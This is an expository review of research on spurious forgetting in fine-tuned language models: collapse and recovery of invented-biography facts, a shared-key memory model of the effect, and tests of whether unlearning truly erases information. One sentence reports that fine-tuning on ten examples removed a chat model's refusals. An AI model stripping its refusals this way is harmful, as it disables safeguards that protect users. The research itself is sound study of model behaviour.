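The recovery also used a lot of old data. Task 0 covers all 100,000 people according to the paper's main text, but 50,000 according to an appendix, so half of its questions would be 150,000 to 300,000. At the batch size used for fine-tuning, one epoch would take about 3,100 to 6,250 steps, or 20 to 40 times as many as the collapse took. The experiment shows that the facts survived, but it doesn't show that access to them can be restored quickly.

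The facts may also have been unusually durable because pretraining repeated each one hundreds of times, by a rough count of tokens. Facts that appear only a few times in a real model's training data could be easier to erase.

Zheng and colleagues express their view as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge". This is a slogan, since they don't measure the two terms separately on a scale that allows addition. A product would fit better than a sum, because a model scores zero if it lacks either the facts or access to them. If 96% of the facts survive and the model can reach 12% of those, it gets about 11.5% right.

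The collapse also happened under other conditions, including five successive tasks and questions that asked for two attributes at once. It didn't depend on an unstable start to training. With plain gradient descent (SGD), it took about 3,000 steps, and about 6,000 at half the learning rate. That matches the 1/η rule that Luo, Lee and colleagues found for lost behaviour. With AdamW, the more common optimiser, the collapse took only five times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate.

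The number of new people mattered more. The model forgot little when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, but forgot substantially more as the number grew. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a small task without large changes to its weights.

### What changed inside the model

Zheng and colleagues studied the first 150 steps by mapping the test loss over a two-dimensional slice of the space of possible weights. One axis is the direction in which the weights moved during those steps, and the other is the direction of their later movement. Along the first axis, the loss on Task 1 falls steeply while the loss on Task 0 rises. The weights then turn and move along the second axis towards a minimum for Task 1, and the loss on Task 0 dips slightly before rising again. The researchers suggest that the dip comes from learning to answer questions again and the rise from storing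 new facts, but the map cannot separate the two effects.

They also measured the angle between the directions in which different training stages changed each weight matrix. An angle near 0° means the directions were the same, and one near 90° means they were unrelated. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same directions as Task 0. Later steps used very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first, and in the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

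Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undo what Task 0 had taught. The rise in Task 0's loss shows this reversal. The angles alone don't, because this measure also gives 0° for an update and its exact reversal.

The measure also depends on how many directions each update uses. The model's internal vectors have 768 dimensions. If an update uses 600 of them, even a random direction will be only about 28° on average from the space the update spans. Some of the difference between bottom and top layers could therefore come from the number of directions rather than the layers' roles.

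The activations changed in stages too. Their main axis of variation, the first principal component, shifted during Task 0 and again in the early and later steps of Task 1. The two Task 1 shifts nearly cancelled, which the researchers see as a sign that both tasks share a pattern for answering questions. But the model still answered only about a tenth of the Task 0 questions correctly at the end, so restoring this component was not enough to restore access.

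### The argument from orthogonal updates

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for how a model could keep information but stop using it correctly. It treats the network as a stack of L linear layers, each of which adds something to its input:

Xˡ = (Wˡ + I)Xˡ⁻¹

Xˡ⁻¹ is the input to layer l, Wˡ is the layer's weight matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which passes the input on unchanged. Under the argument's assumptions, each W has a norm of at most δ, a small number, and fine-tuning adds a change ΔW with a norm of at most ε. The assumptions also include WᵀΔW = 0, which means that any output of ΔW is orthogonal to any output of W.

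The first proposition holds exactly for a single layer with output Y = WX and no residual connection, where the shift in the output is at right angles to every old output. Suppose the old weights write only to the first of two coordinates and the update writes only to the second. An output of (3, 0) might then become (3, 2). The old value is still there, but a later layer that adds the two coordinates now gets 5 instead of 3.

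The second proposition extends this to layers that add their input to their output. It limits the shift's component along the main axis of the activations to at most order δ + ε. However, the whole shift can't be larger than ε times the size of the input, whatever its direction. For inputs of a fixed size, the bound would therefore hold even if the shift ran along the main axis, so the proposition shows that the shift is small but not that it is close to orthogonal to that axis.

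The third proposition limits the total shift after all L layers:

‖X̃ᴸ − Xᴸ‖ ≤ Lε(1 + δ)ᴸ⁻¹‖X⁰‖

X̃ᴸ is the output after fine-tuning. With 12 layers, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the output can shift by up to 34% of the size of the input. If fine-tuning can change only four of the layers, the limit falls to about 11%. This is the formal argument for freezing layers, but according to the formula, freezing the top layers would help as much as freezing the bottom ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and add the assumption that only the bottom layers receive orthogonal updates.

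The theory's assumptions fit the experiment poorly. The theory leaves out the attention and nonlinear steps of real transformers. If a square weight matrix has full rank, its outputs already cover every direction, so only a zero update satisfies WᵀΔW = 0. The researchers measured right angles between two updates, but the assumption concerns the angle between an update and the old weights. Those right angles also appeared mainly after step 150, when most of the accuracy was already lost. The theory illustrates how a model could lose access to a fact, but it doesn't explain this collapse. The evidence that the facts survived comes from the recovery test and doesn't depend on the theory.

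### Freezing and other remedies

If the facts survive, the model should be able to learn Task 1 without losing access to them. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods. The table shows accuracy on both tasks after training on Task 1.

| Method | Task 0 | Task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
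| Replay of generated data | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting the early update | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom 8 layers | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the bottom 7 layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights it estimates were important for the old task. Those estimates correlated only weakly with the update angles, so the method did little to protect the bottom layers in particular. For replay of generated data, the model generated questions and answers for the old task, but fewer than a fifth of its 24,000 samples were valid, distinct and matched the real data. Subtracting a larger share of the early update raised Task 0 accuracy to 30.8% but lowered Task 1 accuracy to 95.8%.

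To test gradient projection, the researchers recorded the direction in which the weights moved during the first 150 steps, then trained again with that direction blocked. The model still forgot, probably because training can disrupt access in many ways. Over ten runs, the recorded directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4.

The freezing method keeps the input embeddings and the bottom layers fixed and trains the rest. It needs no old data, so it is useful when that data is private or lost. Freezing more layers protected Task 0 better at first, but it slowed learning on Task 1 and led to more forgetting late in training. The best result therefore comes from stopping once Task 1 accuracy passes 99%. The comparison includes no run that freezes the top layers instead, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit is specific to the bottom layers.

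Freezing also prevents less of the loss in accuracy than replay does, about 37% compared with about 74% for replaying a fifth of the old data. Repeating those questions could directly account for at most 20 of the 66 percentage points that replay adds. Replay must therefore also preserve or restore access to facts that it does not repeat. But even replay leaves Task 0 accuracy well below the 96% that the recovery test reached, so the model still cannot access many of the surviving facts.

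### Results on real tasks

Zheng and colleagues also tested existing models on real data. In one small experiment, training on ten examples removed a chat model's refusals, and training on ten others restored them. The larger experiments used three sequences of tasks.

The first was TRACE, a benchmark of eight varied tasks, on which they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in sequence. The second task was to judge the tone of financial statements. The model scored 71.3% on it after training, 0% after the fifth task, which was science questions, and 62.4% after the sixth, which was arithmetic. It had no training on financial statements in between, so most of that skill must have survived. Guessing among a few labels would also score above zero, which suggests that the model was answering in the wrong format. Scores on a task about opinions in Chinese posts fell to zero and rebounded at the same points.

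Other losses in TRACE did not reverse. The score on the science questions fell from 59.3% to 24.5% after the next task and was 23.9% at the end. Freezing three layers throughout raised the final average over the eight tasks from 47.4% to 53.2%, but the score on the science questions stayed at 23.9%. More than half of the gain in the average came from one arithmetic task, where the score rose from 27.2% to 55.6%.

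In the other two sequences, models learned new facts in ten batches. One used Llama 3 8B Instruct and 10,000 edited facts, and the other used the much smaller Pythia-410M and questions about 1,023 concepts. The table gives scores after the last batch, averaged over all ten, including the best result among the freezing settings.

| Test | Plain training | Best with freezing | Six layers frozen throughout |
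|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 62.5% | 70.9% | 51.5% |
| Edited facts, reworded | 58.2% | 68.6% | 42.7% |
| Concepts, training questions | 36.0% | 42.2% | 30.3% |
| Concepts, new questions | 12.6% | 14.2% | 7.2% |

The best results came from freezing one or two layers after the first batch. Models with six layers frozen throughout did worse than models given plain training. They learned the training questions in each new batch almost perfectly, but they forgot more of the earlier batches on average and did worse on reworded questions, even those about the batch they had just learned. Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing more layers when the new tasks resemble earlier training, and fewer when they introduce new formats and facts.

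They take the gains as a sign that spurious forgetting occurs in all these settings. But freezing could also work by stopping new training from overwriting stored facts. The two fact-learning sequences had no recovery test with held-out facts, so their scores do not show which kind of forgetting freezing prevented.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics problems at a fairly high learning rate, and its average score on five general tests fell from 68.9% to 22.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its score fell from 84.3% to 8.8%. Guessing would score about 50%, so many of the answers were probably in the wrong format. With a quarter of the learning rate, the average fell only to 64.2%, and freezing one layer as well brought it to 66.1%, so most of the protection came from the lower learning rate.

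### A proposed detector

*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a way to detect during training whether a model is losing facts or only access to them. The detector is based on the idea that task alignment often covers only the first three to five tokens of an answer. It combines a score for how well the model's output matches the right answer with the size of the gradients, the drop in performance, and the similarity of the model's activations to earlier ones. Wang reports that it identifies the type of forgetting correctly in 86.2% to 90.6% of cases.

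The labels behind that figure come from the training recipe, so it doesn't show that the detector can recognise surviving knowledge. Wang produced the "spurious" cases by freezing the bottom 30% of the layers during training, and the "true" cases by training for ten epochs with little old data. Wang didn't test either group on held-out facts to check whether the knowledge had survived. A detector could score well by measuring how much training had changed the activations, especially since Wang also uses the similarity of activations to define the two types.

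The paper also conflicts with the work by Zheng and colleagues that it builds on. It treats freezing as a way to induce spurious forgetting, whereas they proposed it as a remedy. It also says they found that orthogonal updates mainly affect the output layer, when they had found these updates in the bottom layers. The experiments use two sets of classification tasks, whose answers are usually a few words long, so it is unclear what the reported alignment over 12 or more tokens measures. The detector remains a proposal. A fair test would be to run it on models trained on invented biographies and see whether it predicts which facts come back after retraining.

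## How old facts become unreadable and when they return

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain their model on some of the old questions before it could answer the others again. Forgotten facts can also return while a model trains only on new material. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that training a neural network on unrelated associations usually improved its imperfect recall of an old set. They attributed this to the very large number of directions in which a network's weights can move. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found that language models fine-tuned on documents in a repeating cycle begin to recover each document before it appears again. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, sometimes saw a small transformer's recall of invented people from earlier training improve while it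 trained only on new ones, but they didn't explain why.

Palit and colleagues propose an explanation that they worked out in a memory model simple enough to analyse with equations, then tested in transformers trained on invented biographies and in one pretrained language model.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Their main transformer learned six facts about each of 4,000 invented people, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, the researchers randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 in set B. The model learned both sets together until it recalled them perfectly. It then trained for 1,200 steps on 500 new people, whose answers all came from B's half.

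Recall of set B hardly changed at first, but recall of set A collapsed to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The main transformer has only attention layers. In a version that adds the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers, recall of set A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and later declined to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves instead, recall in the same model did not collapse and was still 94% for the old facts after 1,000 steps.

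Most of the facts survived the collapse. At the lowest point, the main transformer recalled only 12% of the set A facts, but for 86% of all set A facts it still ranked the right answer above every other answer in A's half. Random guessing would achieve this less than 2% of the time. Most recall failures occurred because the model ranked an answer from B's half above the right one.

### A memory with shared keys

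The simplified model treats recall as a lookup. Each fact has a key, a vector that represents the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key has two parts:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The direction μ is the same for all facts, e is a random direction specific to one fact, and α sets how much of the key is shared. In the biographies, the shared part comes from wording such as "The hometown of … is", and the specific part comes from the person's name. The dot product of two keys, which measures their overlap, is close to α.

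The network turns a key into probabilities for the possible answers in two steps:

h = W₁k

p = softmax(W₂ · RMS(h))

The matrix W₁ turns the key into a hidden state h. RMS normalisation rescales h to a fixed length, as similar layers do throughout a transformer. The matrix W₂, called the readout, then gives each possible answer a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

In the simulations, vectors had 128 dimensions, α was 0.5, and there were 32 possible answers in two halves of 16. Sets A and B and the new set each had 128 facts, and the new answers all came from B's half. This setup was enough to reproduce the three phases. Recall of set A fell to 17%, recovered to about 55%, and then declined slowly.

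### Why the old facts move together

Let δ_b be the error of new fact b, meaning the direction in which moving its hidden state would increase the loss fastest. To reduce the loss, a training step with learning rate η changes W₁ by −η δ_b k_bᵀ. An old fact a is not in the training data, but its hidden state is W₁kₐ, so it moves too, by −η(k_b · kₐ)δ_b. Averaged over n new facts, and with time scaled so that η drops out, its rate of change is

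dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

Since each overlap k_b · kₐ is about α, this is approximately

dhₐ/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error of the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed. This is the common shift. The approximation ignores the overlaps between the specific parts of the keys, which vary in sign and mostly cancel. In the simulations it stayed within 16% of the exact update until the end of the collapse.

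The direction of the shift depends on what the errors have in common. Early in fine-tuning, the model's predictions for the new keys are spread over both halves of the answers, but every correct answer is in B's half, so all the errors push towards that half. The correct answer within that half varies from fact to fact, so that part of the errors mostly cancels.

A shift like this can hide a fact without erasing it. Suppose the right answer to an old question is in A's half and scores 6, while its closest rivals score 2 in A's half and 1 in B's half. If the shift lowers every score in A's half by 2 and raises every score in B's half by 4, the right answer now scores 4, its rival in A's half scores 0, and its rival in B's half scores 5. The model gives the answer from B's half, but the right answer is still 4 points ahead of its rival in A's half.

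Normalisation makes the collapse worse. If the part of a hidden state that identifies one fact has length 3 and the shift adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5, and rescaling the state to length 3 shrinks the identifying part to 1.8, or 60% of its original length. In the simulations, the identifying parts shrank by about a third, and the old hidden states became much more alike.

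Palit and colleagues confirmed that the facts survived. When recall of set A was at its lowest, undoing only the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared direction μ raised it from 17% to 100%. The readout for these facts also survived. By the end of fine-tuning, the readout weights for A's answers had changed by about 10%, compared with more than 60% for the answers in B's half. The weights for A's answers change only while the model still assigns probability to those answers on the new questions, which it stops doing within a few dozen steps.

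### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Let s be the length of the shift, σ the length of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one new fact, and d the number of dimensions. If these lengths are the same for all new facts, the shift changes at the rate

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The two γ terms are margins averaged over the new facts. The shared margin γ_sh measures how much the shift's direction favours the correct answer over the model's current predictions. The individual margin γ_ind measures the same for the specific parts of the hidden states.

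The γ_sh term describes the direct benefit of moving all the states towards B's half. It starts the shift but drops to about zero once the predictions for the new facts are all in that half, because the shift cannot help the model choose among the answers there.

The γ_ind term exists because normalisation shrinks the specific parts of the hidden states as the shift grows. At first these parts point to wrong answers with high confidence, so γ_ind is negative. Shrinking them reduces the loss, and the shift keeps growing. As the model learns each new fact, the specific parts begin to point to the right answers and γ_ind becomes positive. The shift now makes those answers harder to read, so training reduces it. The old hidden states contain the same shift, so they move back too.

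The collapse comes before the recovery because the model learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each fact. The shared part of the errors affects every hidden state with weight α, while a single fact's own error affects its state with weight 1/n. With α = 0.5 and n = 128 new facts, the shared part has 64 times the weight.

Changing one ingredient at a time gave the results that the equations predict:

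- **Less shared structure in the keys** slowed the collapse. With none, only gradual forgetting remained.
- **New answers from both halves** also left only gradual forgetting. The old states still moved together almost as far, but the push towards B's half was ten times weaker.
- **No normalisation** made the collapse permanent, because the γ_ind term disappears and nothing pulls the shift back. Replacing normalisation with ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero, had the same effect.

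A more general form of the equation, which lets lengths differ between facts, reproduced the measured shift to within 1% of its range. The calculation used margins measured at each step of the same run, so it supports the account of how the margins drive the shift but does not predict the margins.

Recovery is incomplete partly because the force that reverses the shift weakens as the model finishes learning the new facts, and partly because the readout keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

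### Slow erosion of individual facts

Each new fact also shifts each old fact's hidden state slightly, depending on how much the specific parts of the two facts' keys happen to overlap. These shifts differ between old facts, and no term in the equations reverses them, so they build up as long as the new facts produce errors. When the model got a set A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

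Preventing the common shift does not stop this erosion. Blocking changes along the shared direction throughout training eliminated the collapse, and the model still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block.

Replay had a similar limit. Replaying 16 of the 128 facts in set A raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, because it counteracted the shift, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. Counteracting the shift could explain why replay in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also protected answers to questions that it did not repeat.

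Palit and colleagues treat erosion as the truly catastrophic part of forgetting. Subtracting the common shift does not recover eroded facts, but this doesn't prove they were erased, since brief retraining might still restore some of them.

### Tests in the transformers

In the transformers, the researchers recorded how each old fact's answer scores had changed since the start of fine-tuning. They averaged these changes over all the set A facts of the same kind, such as birthplaces, and subtracted the average from each fact's scores. The subtraction removed the collapse in the main transformer and left only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, it raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

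They also tried the reverse, keeping only the average change. Accuracy still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower than in the trained model. So this common shift is only part of the cause of the wrong answers. It brings many old facts close to failing, and the changes specific to each fact then make some of them fail. Without the shift, the specific changes were too small to cause a collapse.

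The shift came mostly from the attention weights that determine what information the model passes on. At the end of the collapse in the main transformer, restoring these weights to their original values removed 84% of the shift, while restoring the weights that determine which tokens the model attends to removed 11%. Zucchet and colleagues had likewise found that attention patterns stayed stable while recall collapsed.

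The timing of the recovery tracked how many of the new facts the model had learned. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, recall of the old facts was lowest between steps 34 and 100, but the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts by then. That range is not a general threshold, because with 125 new people instead of 500, the model had learned 89% of the new facts before the old ones began to return. In the simplified model, the shift peaked when the individual margin turned positive, regardless of the number of new facts.

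The same mechanism may not fully explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed. They drew the new people's answers from the same lists as the old people's, a condition that led to slow forgetting in these transformers. In their experiment, the old facts also remained mostly inaccessible after the model had learned almost all the new ones. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main features of their own collapse in a small memory with random keys that had no built-in shared part, so a fast collapse can probably have other causes too.

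### Results in a pretrained model

The pretrained model was OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The researchers tracked its recall of 422 real facts, such as which company makes a product, while fine-tuning it on new facts in two separate runs. One run used randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for 250 invented people. The other used 1,415 real facts that the model did not know about which company makes a product. No new answer began with the same token as any old answer.

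In the first 25 to 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, even though the training data contained none of them. For every newly correct answer, the model had already ranked that answer above the other possible answers, but below some continuation that was not an answer. Training on text full of facts made the model more likely to continue with an answer. This is the opposite of format loss, and it shows that a gain in recall after fine-tuning need not involve new knowledge either.

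Recall then fell in both runs. It partly recovered in the run with invented people but kept declining in the run with real products. In a further run with 1,000 invented people, recall fell further and stayed low longer.

In the simplified model, the common shift comes from a rank-one change to W₁ that dominates early in fine-tuning. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, the largest of which is called its top singular component. To test whether a common shift was hiding the old facts in OLMo, the researchers subtracted the top singular component from the total change in each of 112 weight matrices and tested the edited model. They then restored the unedited weights so that the edit did not affect the training run.

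| New facts | Step | Old facts, trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored most of the lost recall in both runs, although the component it removed made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change. Most of the old facts that had seemed lost after training on real products were therefore still in the model. This fits a separate theory from *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) that new training shifts old predictions through the overlap between tasks, and that the resulting forgetting is concentrated in a few directions.

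Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same size had no effect on recall, so the size of the edit can't be the explanation. But this is a weak control, because a random direction is unlikely to matter much for any particular fact. Removing the second-largest component would be a stricter test of whether the largest one is special.

The edit also made the model forget many of the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models with the same recall of the new facts. For real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%. For the same recall of new facts, the edit therefore leaves the model able to recall more old facts than stopping training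 earlier does, though the advantage is small at the later stage.

### Why useful patterns may keep old facts hidden

The names of the invented people give no clue to their employers or birth cities. Once the model's predictions have moved towards the new answers, the shift can't help further, and the model has to learn each fact separately. Product names often do give clues, since the name of a car suggests a carmaker. A shift that reflects such patterns keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so training is less likely to undo it.

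The equation for the shift leads to the same conclusion. Once γ_ind is positive, the shift tends towards the length

s = σγ_sh / γ_ind

For arbitrary facts, γ_sh is close to zero, so the shift tends to disappear. If the shared direction stays useful, γ_sh stays positive, and some of the shift remains.

Palit and colleagues conclude that what helps a model generalise to new facts may also keep it from recovering old ones. The real products were easier to learn: by step 80, the model recalled 46% of the facts about them but only 3% of those about invented people. This measures how fast the model learned the training facts and doesn't show that it could name the makers of products it had not trained on.

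The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways. One is about people with invented names, and the other is about products with real names. Each person has four facts, with answers from a pool of 66, while each product has only a manufacturer, drawn from 407. Shuffling the manufacturers among the same products would be a more direct test. If useful patterns keep the model from recalling the old facts, its recall should improve again when the manufacturers are random.

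At step 400, the model trained on real products still recalled 55% of the old facts, while the one trained on invented people recalled 38%, even though only the second model's recall had begun to recover. The researchers observed this difference in recovery in a single pretrained model, fine-tuned on new answers chosen to avoid the old ones. They expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker with ordinary data, but think the collapse may be more general.

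### Forgetting among similar names

Experiments on another pretrained model support the idea that overlapping keys cause forgetting, but they point more to erosion than to a common shift. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5 1.5B new facts that assigned invented places to countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. After a million new facts with realistic names, accuracy on real places the model had known fell by 39 percentage points. With random codes, it fell by no more than 4 points, whether there were a thousand new facts or a million.

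Forgetting also increased with the degree of similarity. The researchers replaced one or two tokens in each realistic name with pieces of random code and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind. The drops were 10.3 points for unaltered names, 7.2 with one token replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for fully random codes. The original model's internal representations of these names ranked in the same order by similarity to those of real cities.

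But with a million realistic names, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points whether the new answers were real countries, invented countries or random codes. If a common shift had caused the loss, the invented countries and codes should have done more harm, because they differed from the old answers. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the representations of known places changed position relative to one another, whereas a common shift would have moved them together.

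Kaplan and colleagues' training data may explain the difference, because it included facts that the model already knew, which act as a form of replay. In Palit and colleagues' simplified model, replay prevents much of the collapse of old facts but little of their erosion, so most of what Kaplan and colleagues measured could be erosion. Their own equations describe a process similar to erosion, in which the disturbance to an old fact grows with the number of new facts and the average of their squared overlaps with it. Repeating the experiment without the known facts, and testing every few steps, would show whether a temporary collapse also appears.

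## What a recovered ability proves

Researchers have restored abilities that models forgot during fine-tuning by translating a prompt, retraining a model on half of its old questions, or subtracting part of a weight change. In each case, the argument is that the weights must still have held the ability, because the intervention supplied too little information to teach it again.

Repeating the original test usually shows whether an ability came back. It is harder to establish how much of the ability the intervention supplied, and the less it supplied, the stronger the evidence that the ability survived fine-tuning. Copying the original weights over the tuned ones would restore every ability, even those fine-tuning had erased, so that recovery is no evidence that the tuned model still stored them. But if a model forgets an invented person's random birthday and then recalls it without being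 shown it again, fine-tuning very probably did not erase it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure by asking whether the weights would be predictably different if the fact were different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949 and the tuned model would have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training, then those weights hold nothing about the date. Formally,

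I(W; Y) = 0

W is the weights after training, Y is the answer, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing W reduces uncertainty about Y. The definition only suits answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge, which is a problem when applying it to skills.

### Prompts and unrelated training data

A prompt can carry only a limited amount of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 20-token prompt carries at most 332. Naming one university out of 300 takes 8.2 bits, so even a prompt written by someone who knew every answer could encode only about 40 such facts. If it restores a thousand, the rest must come from the model. Trying 1,000 prompts and keeping the one with the best score can add at most 10 bits of information about the answers. The limit disappears if every question gets its own prompt, as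 in Sun and colleagues' search for meaningless strings. It is also of little use for tests with few answers or simple patterns, where a short hint can raise the score a lot. Conjugate prompting, which uses one fixed rule, avoids both problems.

Further training on unrelated data can supply even less of a recovered ability. Palit and colleagues' transformers recovered old facts while training on new data that contained none of the answers, so the facts could not have come from that data. The argument is weaker for real text, because the new data may repeat the old facts.

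### Held-out facts and models that never knew them

Retraining on old material supplies information, so the test must use facts that the retraining doesn't cover. Deeb and Roger designed such a test for unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen information from a model. They split the facts the model should have lost into groups, retrained it on some groups, and tested it on another, much as Zheng and colleagues did with invented people.

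Retraining could also raise the score by making the model better at taking the test. Deeb and Roger therefore gave the original model the same retraining and divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. They tested three unlearning methods on facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events. When unlearning had done little harm to other abilities, the ratio was at least 88% for every method, so most of the information was still in the weights.

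The ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on a four-option test and the unlearned one scores 61.6%. The ratio is 88%, but the model has recovered 81% of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

The test also needs a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger trained such a model on some of a set of invented birthdays and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, slightly above guessing, and picking the best of several runs could account for much of that difference. The groups of birthdays therefore shared little or no information. Without this check, a good score after retraining could mean that the held-out answers were easy to infer.

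A third check shows whether the test can find facts that are certainly still in the model. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then hid some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the weights that held them could not change. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on others to 83%.

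They also tested a model that had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, and two of the three unlearning methods left a ratio below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Since the test can recover birthdays that survive unlearning, these two methods may have removed the birthdays rather than just blocked access to them. Facts from an earlier round of fine-tuning may therefore be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, although this result comes from a single dataset. The unlearning methods were also meant to remove facts, so the results don't show how much ordinary fine-tuning erases.

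### Savings in relearning

Another approach is to measure how fast the ability returns. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself learning them again. He called the reduction in time "savings":

savings = (L − R) / L

Savings is (L − R) / L, where L is the time or number of examples needed to learn the material and R is the time or number needed to relearn it. When Ebbinghaus relearned lists after a day, he saved about a third of the original time. Savings can detect traces of a list that a person can no longer recite at all.

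Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut brought a related idea to neural networks in 1987. They gave each connection two weights, one that changed slowly and one that changed fast but decayed towards zero. After new learning had blurred a set of old associations, rehearsing a few of them restored the others too, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes that the new learning had made to the slow ones. The unrehearsed associations served as a held-out test.

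Relearning speed alone is hard to interpret because it's unclear what to compare it with. As Deeb and Roger point out, relearning a set of facts in 200 examples doesn't show whether the facts were hidden or erased. Comparing this with the original learning helps only partly, since the model may have become better at learning facts of that kind. Suppose it first needed 1,000 examples, so relearning took 80% fewer. If the same tuned model can learn an equally large set of new facts in 250 examples, most of those savings come from general familiarity with the task. Relearning the old facts takes only 20% fewer examples than learning the new ones.

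The new facts should match the old ones in form, difficulty and number, and the model should learn both sets from the same starting weights. A separate model that never knew the old facts is a less useful comparison, because it may also differ in how quickly it learns anything. Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure, because some training methods are designed to slow later fine-tuning regardless of what the weights still hold.

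### Reading a forgotten task from activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. To study forgetting, researchers freeze the model after it has learned a new task, train a probe on labelled examples from the old task, and test the probe on other examples from that task. If the probe does well, the activations still separate the old categories, even if the model's answers no longer do.

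Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on five of the ten categories in a set of small photographs, then on the other five. The table shows the network's accuracy on the first five categories before and after it was trained on the second five.

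| Source of the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | about 85% | 63.6% |
| Probe on the last block of layers | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Probe on the third block | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| Probe on the first block | 63.5% | 64.6% |

The network's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, while the accuracy of a probe on its last block fell by only 5.7. Davari and colleagues explain how such a gap can arise. Shuffling the order of the features that enter the output layer would make the network's answers useless without removing any information from the features.

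The last row shows why a probe's accuracy needs a baseline. The first block mostly responds to simple features such as edges and colours, yet a probe on it is as accurate as the network after forgetting. Much of that accuracy must come from the probe's own training. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which a network learned ten tasks in sequence. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, but a probe on its first block of layers then scored 66.9%. The network had never done that well on the task, so the probe's score cannot come only from what the network had learned.

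Trivedi and Melwani take such results as evidence that forgetting is mainly a loss of access. Two of their other arguments add little support. They note that saved copies of the network from earlier in training still solve the old tasks, but these copies don't show what the final weights contain. They also train a new output layer on the old task with the rest of the network frozen, which recovers 75.7% of the original accuracy. This is essentially another linear probe and needs the same baseline, a probe on a network that never learned the task, which they don't report.

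A sequence of tasks already contains such a baseline, because the later tasks are unknown to the network until it reaches them. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) compared past and future tasks in this way in *Heads collapse, features stay*. They call a loss of accuracy in the network's output "shallow" forgetting and a loss in a probe's accuracy "deep" forgetting. When training included no old data, the average features of past categories soon had almost no component in the directions the network used for its current categories. In this respect, past categories resembled those the network had not yet learned.

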